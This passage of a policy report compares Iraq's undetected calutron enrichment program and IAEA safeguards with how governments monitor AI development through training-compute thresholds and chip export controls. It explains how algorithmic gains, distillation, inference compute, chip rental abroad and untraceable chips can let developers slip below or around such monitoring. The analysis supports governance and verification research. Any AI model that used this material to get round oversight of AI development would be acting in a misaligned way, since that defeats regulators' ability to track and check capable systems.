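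A government that accepts the Protocol has to describe every building on a nuclear site and report the country's uranium mines and ore plants. It must also declare any workshop that makes electromagnetic separators and any enrichment research, even if the research uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site with a day's notice, or two hours' if they are already there, and take samples.

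These rules would probably have exposed the calutrons at Tuwaitha. Iraq would have had to list building 80, and inspectors could have swabbed its floor during one of their twice-yearly visits. Tarmiya is a harder case because it was not part of a declared site, and Iraq could have left it off the list. The Protocol lets inspectors ask for samples from an undeclared place, but they need a reason to choose it.

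The IAEA reports that the Protocol was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements by 30 June 2025. It also reports that in 2024, 137 states had both the Protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the kind Iraq had signed, but the agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only for declared material.

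Joining the Additional Protocol is voluntary. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 47 states that had comprehensive safeguards but no Protocol in force at the end of 2024. Brazil opposes making the Protocol the standard for safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

A government can also stop applying the Protocol. Iran signed it in 2003 and applied it for two periods without ratifying it. In February 2021 Iran told the IAEA that it would stop on the 23rd, according to a timeline from KVIA, a Texas television station. The Board later asked for a full assessment of whether Iran had undeclared nuclear material, as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records.

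By November 2026 the IAEA had lost far more in Iran than its access under the Protocol. Its inspectors had been shut out of key sites since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed several of them (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). A further war began on 28 February 2026. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). At a Board meeting on 19 November, Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

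One disputed site is an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it in 2025 but has never let the IAEA inspect it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Unlike at Tarmiya, where inspectors did not know there was anything to visit, they know what the Isfahan plant is for but still can't check it.

### Natanz and the Syrian reactor

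In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz, which it said would make reactor fuel. That December the Institute for Science and International Security published commercial satellite images of the site and identified it as a probable centrifuge plant. The National Council may have got its information from a foreign intelligence service, but this is unproven.

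Iran had not yet signed the Protocol or accepted the 1992 rule on early notice, so Natanz, like Ash Sharqat before it, was a large enrichment plant that the government did not yet have to report. Inspectors first visited Natanz in February 2003. Sampling proved useful later that year at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had tested centrifuges. Iran delayed the inspectors and renovated the building, but their samples still contained enriched uranium.

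Israeli intelligence identified the Syrian reactor in 2007, reportedly from photographs its agents had copied from a Syrian official's computer. American analysts had already noticed the building on satellite images but had not worked out its purpose. Israel bombed it that September, and the United States told the IAEA about it only in April 2008. By the time inspectors arrived in June, Syria had cleared away the wreckage and put up a new building. But their samples contained particles of processed uranium, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

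In both countries, outsiders told inspectors where to look and the inspectors then gathered evidence, much as in Iraq in 1991. The reforms have done more to help inspectors prove what a site is than to help them find it. Governments also still decide when to share what they know, and in the Syrian case they waited until the reactor was gone.

### How 1991 changed later estimates

The surprise made British analysts more pessimistic. The Iraq Inquiry found that the discoveries of 1991 had a significant effect on the Joint Intelligence Committee, which afterwards tended to judge Iraq's potential on a "worst case" basis. The Committee of Privy Counsellors found that underestimates influenced later papers for longer than overestimates did, though both deserved equal attention.

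The committee found the drift towards the worst case mainly in papers on chemical and biological weapons. The nuclear papers were least affected. The committee called them thorough and balanced, and praised the JIC for saying where it had been wrong before. For much of the 1990s, the JIC held that Iraq would need about five years to build a bomb if all UN controls ended.

Just before the 1991 war, British analysts calculated that Iraqi factories could make 3,000 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical agent a year. Assuming two years of production at full capacity, they estimated a stockpile of 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Iraq later declared that it had made 3,859 tonnes in total and had used most of it against Iran, a claim UN inspectors could not fully verify. After May 1991, JIC papers no longer explained that the estimate assumed full production. Anyone who took it for an ordinary estimate would have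 thought that even an honest Iraqi declaration fell short.

The calutrons were only one cause. By 1994–95 the JIC had become less worried about hidden stockpiles. Its suspicions grew again after Hussein Kamel defected in 1995 and Iraq admitted to a large biological weapons program it had concealed.

*Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the WMD Commission's 2005 report, says that the "humbling discovery" of 1991 influenced American analysts' assessments throughout the following decade. In 1994 the JAEIC predicted that Iraq would try to revive its program, most likely with centrifuges, and would work hard to hide it. In 1997 the committee had no firm evidence of a revival. It thought Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb, but could not tell whether that period had already begun.

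The commission considered it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still wanted weapons. But analysts mistakenly let the suspicion become a presumption, and in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons. When they found little evidence, the CIA suggested this was partly because Iraq was good at hiding things.

Good concealment can make a lack of evidence less informative, but it doesn't make it evidence of a program. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that Iraq has restarted its program, and a 30 percent chance each year that a restarted program would be noticed. After three years without any sign, the probability of a restart falls from 50 to about 26 percent. An analyst who remembers the calutrons might put the yearly chance of noticing at only 5 percent, but the probability would still fall, to about 46 percent.

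### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, and in June Jordanian authorities seized part of a shipment from China. The CIA believed the tubes were for centrifuge rotors. Iraq already had an 81-millimetre rocket, copied from the Italian Medusa, that used tubes of the same alloy and size. Iraq had declared those tubes to inspectors in 1996.

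The table shows how each side read the evidence. It draws on the WMD Commission and on the Iraq Survey Group, which studied the rocket drawings after the 2003 invasion.

| Feature | Case for centrifuges | Case for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy, 7075-T6 | The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought it suggested a nuclear use | Fourteen countries had made rockets from it |
| Outer diameter, 81 mm | Wide enough to enrich uranium, though inefficiently | The same as Iraq's rocket |
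| Wall, 3.3 mm | Similar to some early centrifuge designs, according to the CIA | The same as Iraq's rocket, and too thick for a good rotor |
| Tolerances | Tighter than army specialists thought a rocket needed | Iraqi engineers had tightened them to make the rocket more accurate |
| Price | Up to $17.50 a tube, which most agencies thought high | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for tubes with looser tolerances |

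Everyone agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, but they would have made poor ones. Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested them for the CIA. Iraq's pre-war prototype with a carbon-fibre rotor could do four to five times as much separative work as a centrifuge made from these tubes. The prototype had reached 1.9 separative work units a year, so a tube centrifuge would manage about 0.4 or 0.5. Twenty-five kilograms of weapon-grade uranium takes about 5,000 units, so producing that much in a year would take more than 10,000 machines. The commission's figure is 10,000 to 14,000 machines for one bomb a year.

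Iraq wanted enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges. The Department of Energy pointed out that no country seeking a first bomb had ever run nearly that many. To use the tubes in centrifuges, Iraq would also have had to shorten them and remove metal from the inside and outside, which made no sense if it was paying for very precise dimensions.

The CIA answered that Iraq would build the design it could manage, even if it wasn't the best one. The only centrifuges Iraq had built without much foreign help used old designs with thick aluminium rotors. The same argument would have been correct about calutrons in the 1980s. By 2002 the CIA was more willing to believe Iraq would take a crude route, but it needed evidence that Iraq was doing so.

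Evidence about the rocket was easy to get, and one CIA officer proposed obtaining the Medusa's specifications to see whether the tubes matched. The agency turned the idea down in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said they were for rockets, analysts at the CIA and the army's National Ground Intelligence Center called this a cover story and counted it in favour of centrifuges. The statement alone was weak evidence either way, because Iraq would have said the same whether it was lying or telling the truth.

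The agencies set out their positions in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002:

- The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the agency that analyses satellite images judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.
- The Department of Energy thought they were probably for rockets. It still agreed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program, partly because of reports about uranium from Niger that turned out to rest on forged documents.
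- The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the tubes were probably for rockets and was the only agency to reject the conclusion that Iraq had revived its program.

The other evidence was thin, and some of it was wrong. The estimate said that many staff at a planned magnet factory had worked on Iraq's centrifuges before 1991. In fact they had worked on its calutron program, which the agencies had missed eleven years earlier.

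The JIC was more careful. It told ministers in March 2002 that it had no definitive intelligence linking the tubes to a nuclear program. The British government's public dossier that September repeated this caution but didn't mention that the tubes would need substantial re-engineering for use in centrifuges. The Committee of Privy Counsellors thought this omission made the tubes look more suitable than they were.

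After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had intended the tubes for centrifuges, but it confirmed that the tolerances had been odd. One Iraqi engineer had demanded twice the precision he needed in one dimension so that the tubes would pass military inspection. In late 2002 Iraq test-fired rockets with less precise tubes made in Iraq, and they worked. Analysts had noticed a real anomaly, but it came from how Iraqi managers and engineers behaved.

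Whether politics affected the estimate remains disputed. The commission found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements. Ellen Laipson, a former vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, argues in the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation* that the commission asked too narrow a question, because analysts working for a confident administration that openly disliked contrary views could have been influenced without anyone ordering a change. An Energy Department analyst told the commission that, before the war, the department had not wanted to say Iraq wasn't reviving its program.

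The expectation that Iraq would use centrifuges helped hide a real program in 1990 and contributed to the mistaken belief in 2002 that Iraq had one. Control lists influenced what analysts noticed both times. In the 1980s Iraq's iron and copper were on no list and attracted little attention. High-strength aluminium tubes more than 75 millimetres across were on the dual-use list because they can serve as centrifuge rotors, so an order for 81-millimetre tubes was bound to raise an alarm. This was a good reason to investigate, but it could not show what Iraq wanted the tubes for.

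Inspectors were in a much better position to answer that question than they had been in 1990. Laipson writes that UNSCOM came to know more about Iraq than any government did, yet American analysts assumed that a UN body could not be as tough-minded as they were. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and investigated the tubes. On 7 March 2003, 13 days before the invasion began, the IAEA reported that Iraq had probably not wanted them for centrifuges. The Committee of Privy Counsellors was surprised that British officials did not re-evaluate their intelligence as inspections kept finding little.

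## Computing power as the watched route in AI

Governments that want to know who is building powerful AI mostly watch computing power, much as they once watched for centrifuge parts in Iraq. Their main measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year.

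### Why chips are easy to watch

Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer gets 40 percent of that in practice, one chip would take almost 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips, which would cost nearly $900 million at an assumed $30,000 each, not counting buildings or electricity.

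Few companies can supply such an order. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. A government can therefore affect much of the world's supply by regulating a handful of firms. By contrast, a new training method may fit into a few pages, and a dataset can cross a border as a file, so customs officers have no shipment to inspect.

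### Thresholds and chip controls in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models exceed a threshold of training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced ones. Its developer must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this category.

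Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it. In its guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission reasons that companies allocate compute long before a large training run and so can tell in advance that they will meet the threshold. This is an advantage over testing what a model can do, which has to wait until the model exists. According to EUbusiness, the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

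California chose a threshold ten times higher. Its law SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish safety frameworks. A federal executive order of October 2023 had used the same figure to require developers to report such training runs. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025.

American export controls have limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company that could not legally buy a chip could still rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* points out. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop this by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it considers an "unacceptable risk of diversion", according to *US moves to block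 China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). The department was also trying to stop smuggling, AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reports. Two days later, Deccan Chronicle ran a Bloomberg story titled *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

A threshold on training operations fails if a developer can reach the same ability with fewer operations, or can add ability after training. Chip controls still have some effect on ability added after training, because that work needs chips too.

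### How a fixed threshold erodes

Researchers combine progress in hardware and software in one formula:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a better method lets a model reach a given score with half the operations, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. A developer with the same chips then has twice the effective compute. Such gains are called algorithmic progress, although some of them come from better data.

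Suppose the compute needed for some ability halves every h months. After t months, the need has fallen from C₀ to:

C = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

The computing power needed for a given task falls to a tenth of its starting value, C₀, when t = h × log₂10, or about 3.3 × h. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a large set of past language models to estimate a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3. With the halving time rounded to eight months, a task that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ after about 27 months. A developer could then do it without crossing California's threshold, and soon afterwards without crossing the EU's.

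Anson Ho, the paper's first author, now thinks progress is faster. In Epoch AI's newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's best guess is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to 50-fold. At that rate, the 27 months would shrink to 12. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the gain at about sixfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, quotes a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. The highest of these estimates is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of dangers from advanced AI.

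| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Time for a 10²⁶ task to fall to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× | 28 months |
| Amodei, 2025 | 4× | 20 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | 6× | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10× | 12 months |
| MIRI | 60× | 7 months |

Later work has not narrowed the range much. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) still gave 3 to 60 times a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needed a rate for a model of how AI might speed up its own development, and found that existing estimates differed by a factor of ten. Uncertainty about the rate accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the model's main result.

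The estimates differ so much partly because companies often keep their training compute secret. One common method is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure the trend. With few models, the result can be badly wrong. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, it would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million. The other method is to fit a statistical model, which may assume that every company has equally good software at any given time. Ho concedes that the true rate could be up to nine times slower once this assumption is corrected.

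MIRI's figure follows the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far, so it measures how quickly developers catch up with what somebody has already done, rather than progress in general. Catching up should be easier than getting there first, because developers can copy published methods and learn from the leader's outputs. For a regulator worried about a dangerous ability spreading, the catch-up rate is more relevant than the rate of general progress.

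### Better algorithms and better data

Some algorithmic changes get more learning out of each operation. The Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, replaced the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. Other changes avoid unnecessary operations. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, sends each piece of text through only part of its network. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain from this change at a factor of two, based on earlier studies. Developers have also learned to divide a compute budget better between a larger model and more training text. None of these changes requires a purchase that a licensing officer would see.

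Better data may matter more. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens, or word fragments, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The makers of the 2025 collection drew on the whole web and trained a classifier to pick out text that improves models. At the largest scale tested, better recipes cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 3.7, and better data by a factor of 12.

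Patel and Han measured a combined improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years, much less than the 44-fold improvement that multiplying the two gains (3.7 × 12) would give. At the measured rate, the computation needed for a task would take five years to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, one ten-millionth of the California threshold, and they tested the models on fairly easy questions. They suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well.

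Filtering also draws on a fixed stock of web pages. Developers can add synthetic data, text that a model writes for training, but Patel and Han did not test this. Ho suggests that better data, including synthetic data, might account for most software progress, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. But Ho is not convinced that the numbers support this, and thinks that algorithms that help mainly at large scale also play an important role. Spending on data also leaves records, but a compute threshold does not measure it.

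### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. It can save a lot of compute. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute.

Part of the saving arises because researchers usually count only the student's compute and leave out the teacher's. If the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP, a student with DistilBERT's ratio of student to teacher compute would take 3 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the EU threshold. If another company owns the teacher, the student's developer never needs the chips that trained the teacher.

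Distillation is much less useful for getting ahead. Ho notes that it reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but does not help the developer with the largest training run go further with the same compute. Someone still has to train the teacher model that the distilled model learns from. Distillation also does not obviously explain most of the measured progress, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast gains.

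### Reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text. Developers then increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a checker marks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. OpenAI used this method to produce o1, the first widely used "reasoning" model, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, an index of the group's research, describes the resulting improvement as equal to the Transformer's on some benchmarks. Ho and a colleague, Arden Berg, estimate that early reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics tests by as much as a roughly tenfold increase in compute would have.

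GPT-5 shows how ranking models by training compute can mislead. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it focused on the later stages of training with a smaller model. But Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again. In principle, compute used for reinforcement learning also counts toward the EU threshold, since the Act covers a model's cumulative training compute, but companies publish too little about these later stages for outsiders to estimate the trend.

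Inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it runs, is a more serious gap because the training total does not include it. A model can use more of it by reasoning longer before it answers, or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives the example of a hacking agent that scans many databases and tests many exploits. It argues that smaller models can match larger ones in this way, and that reinforcement learning has made the extra compute more effective.

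In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) warned that rapid growth in inference would "derail" governance based on training-compute thresholds. The effect is less clear if developers use the extra inference during training, for instance by letting a model think at length and then teaching its successor to reach the same answers quickly. Ord thinks this could revive the scaling of pretraining or let models repeatedly improve themselves.

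Ord expects open-weight models, which anyone can download, to become less important if capability depends on heavy inference. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* instead predicts that inference will narrow their gap with private models, so malicious users may turn to them. Both could be right, because a group with many chips can get more out of a downloaded model than before, while a group with few chips can't do the long inference runs. Chip controls therefore remain partly effective when training thresholds do not. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view among researchers that thresholds are still useful as a first screen but aren't enough on their own.

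### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek used several of these routes at once. It released DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, in December 2024. The model's technical report gave a training time of 2.788 million chip-hours and a cost of $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour. The model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

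A standard rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the executive order, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed close to o1. In a later paper in *Nature*, the company put the cost of the additional training at $294,000, about 5 percent of the figure for V3.

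DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers one training run. DeepSeek said in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of owning the chips, which were Nvidia H800s, a version designed to comply with the first American export controls. The United States banned their sale to China in October 2023. If DeepSeek learned from other companies' models, the figure also leaves out the compute used to train those models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of such distillation.

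Ordinary progress explains only part of how quickly DeepSeek caught up. R1 came out four months after the first version of o1, and even if efficiency improved tenfold a year, the compute needed would fall by only about half in that time. Ho finds the speed less mysterious if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation, but also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that distillation does not fully explain how Chinese models keep up. OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap in compute was.

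Governments reacted mainly to the app and the chips. Italy's data protection authority ordered the app blocked within days because of how DeepSeek handled personal data, and Taiwan and Australia barred it from government devices. In April 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives recommended tighter chip controls in a report on DeepSeek. That month the US government also began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek had already published its training methods and the model itself, so these measures could not withdraw either.

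In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best American models by some months. When Amazon released the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of it on two coding tests, The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. Export controls have therefore not kept Chinese developers far behind, but the controls may be one reason the gap persists.

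### What still takes a lot of compute

The strongest evidence for watching compute comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who tried to find out which inventions had produced the measured gains. They changed one component at a time in a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate results would have predicted 21.7. Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

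Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending these curves to 2023 budgets of about 10²² FLOP, and including the estimated gain from a better balance between model size and data, brings the total gain to about 3,360-fold. The move to Transformers and the better balance account for 88 percent of that total on a logarithmic scale.

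A developer with few chips gains much less from the same algorithmic advances. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have produced only a 20-fold gain, compared with 32-fold from better hardware. Having few chips might also slow the discovery of new methods, because an idea that helps only at large scale can look ordinary in a small trial. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they get too far ahead of the available training compute. In that case, even a sudden leap in algorithms would have a limited effect until developers had more chips.

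The experiments were small, however. Ho notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result for 2023 comes from extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and left out reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023. Data may be the biggest omission, because Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

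Their results also cast doubt on using any past rate to predict how fast a threshold will erode. They found that efficiency grew overall by a factor of about 2.1 a year, which would cut the computing a task needs from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵ in 37 months. But this gain is relative to the LSTM, which developers have already abandoned. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers seems to become 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but stays just twice as efficient when compared with ordinary Transformers. A threshold set for today's models will therefore erode only if developers find new savings.

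Whether physical compute or software contributes more to the growth of effective compute depends on which efficiency estimate is right. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that physical compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year and, conservatively, that effective compute grows tenfold. This leaves a factor of 2.5 for algorithms, so physical compute supplies about 60 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency alone grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, physical compute's share falls below 40 percent.

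Google's recent accounts differ on how much AI has contributed to its progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research from using AI. The company attributed the model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. Google had released several more models by then, so the October finding may already be out of date.

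## Where the comparison between Iraq and AI holds and where it fails

Several authors have compared nuclear monitoring with AI monitoring, and some of them discuss Iraq, but none appears to have compared Iraq's calutrons with AI progress made through algorithms or data. That comparison is an analogy rather than a research finding, and it fails in several ways.

### Published comparisons

The most common comparison is between AI chips and uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares AI training to the steps that turn ore into enriched uranium, each of which is slow, difficult, expensive and possible to monitor. It suggests that chips may be even easier to control, because some steps in their supply chain depend on a single company, but warns that inspectors could not use the same technical methods on them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA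 for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also makes the comparison, arguing that in both fields one key input is hard to produce and could be regulated.

Baker (2023) draws more on Iraq in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, attributing the failure there to safeguards that were not designed to find secret sites. Experts have suggested, as one explanation, that the negotiators thought most countries could not master the whole process of making nuclear material. Baker concludes that governments should set up an AI monitoring system early, even if it is incomplete, and make it easy to strengthen. The proposal covers only training on large numbers of specialised chips, because algorithms and data are "harder to track". It therefore leaves out the kind of progress the calutron analogy is about.

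*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by Scher of MIRI, considers algorithms and asks how governments could check that nobody was breaking a ban on certain AI research. Scher cites the Butler Review on how agencies detected secret weapons programs in the past, and judges that AI research would be harder to detect. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) also mentions Iraq's undeclared sites and foreign purchases, but it is about how AI could affect the spread of nuclear weapons.

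### Where the cases are alike

In both cases, governments watch an input because they can't easily see the capability it produces. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls training compute "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself". Shipments of rotor steel were an equally indirect sign of Iraq's ability to enrich uranium. An official in 1989 could have counted every shipment to Iraq and learned nothing about its main enrichment program, which used calutrons instead of centrifuges.

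The cases are probably most alike in that officials' records depend on which inputs the rules cover. Iraq's centrifuge suppliers needed licences, while the foundries that cast iron for the calutrons did not. Today chip exports and very large training runs leave official records, but a company doesn't have to file anything comparable when it finds a better training method or buys better data.

In both fields, a neglected method can also improve without attracting much notice. Iraqi engineers added modern electronics to a machine that most experts had dismissed. AI researchers proposed the mixture-of-experts design in 1991, and it became common in the largest language models only in the 2020s. The calutrons never worked well, however, so Iraq is a good example of outsiders missing a program but not of an unfashionable method overtaking the favourite.

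### Where they differ

Iraq's calutron program was physically enormous, and large AI data centres are conspicuous too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, so Tarmiya's 175-megawatt substation could have powered about 135,000 of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several ways to monitor such sites.

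Inventing an algorithm can take far less computing power. A 2025 study that Scher cites found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 had needed fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10²¹ operations in total. Eight of these chips draw about 10 kilowatts and, at 40 percent of full speed, could perform that many operations in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such small clusters.

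A developer still needs many more chips to find out whether an invention matters. Scher reports that many ideas that do well in small experiments disappoint at larger scale, and Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that the biggest gains depend on scale. Training a leading model with the new method takes even more chips.

The AI case is less alarming than Iraq's in one important respect. Calutrons could replace centrifuges completely, so a count of centrifuges revealed nothing about them. Better algorithms can't replace chips in the same way, because a developer's effective compute is the computing power of its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. A government that counts a developer's chips correctly but misses a tenfold gain in efficiency will underestimate its effective compute by a factor of ten. That is a serious error, but the government still knows which developer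 to ask about, whereas before 1991 no government knew to ask what Tarmiya was for.

The argument assumes that governments can find the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them, and that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay about a proposed agreement between the United States and China, gives a more optimistic estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that 98.5 percent of existing chips could be tracked down. But 1.5 percent of 20.2 million is about 300,000 chips. If they were as fast as H100s and somebody gathered them in one place, they could carry out ten training runs of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. *How to Catch a GPU* considers a site with 100,000 chips difficult but not impossible to hide.

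Another difference is that Iraq used an old method. An analyst in the 1980s could have listed the known ways to enrich uranium and asked which Iraq could manage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly asks what changes in how developers build AI would alter which chips governments have to monitor. Analysts can answer this for known methods such as distillation or longer reasoning, but they can't list algorithms that nobody has invented. The obvious lesson of Iraq, to consider more routes, is therefore less helpful for AI.

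AI companies also have reasons to show what they have made. Iraq hid its calutrons for nine years, whereas DeepSeek published R1 and anyone could test it. Most surprises in AI therefore end when a company releases its model, which may be too late to prevent harm. Daley points out that a monitoring system provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

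Finally, Iraq broke an agreement when it enriched uranium in secret, but no treaty forbids a company from training a powerful model or inventing a more efficient algorithm. A government that discovers such a project may therefore find nothing illegal and have no right to stop it.

### Unreleased models

Outsiders learn nothing from public releases about the models that companies keep to themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios based on more than two dozen sources, found that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Employees were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

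The sources are anonymous and the article gives no measurement of the gap, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied the gap in the replies that Mills quotes. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

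A government could know where all of a company's chips are and how much compute each training run used, and still not know what the resulting model can do. This blind spot has little to do with algorithms or with expecting a particular route. The closest Iraqi parallel is Tuwaitha, where IAEA inspectors knew the site well but had no right to enter the building with the calutrons.

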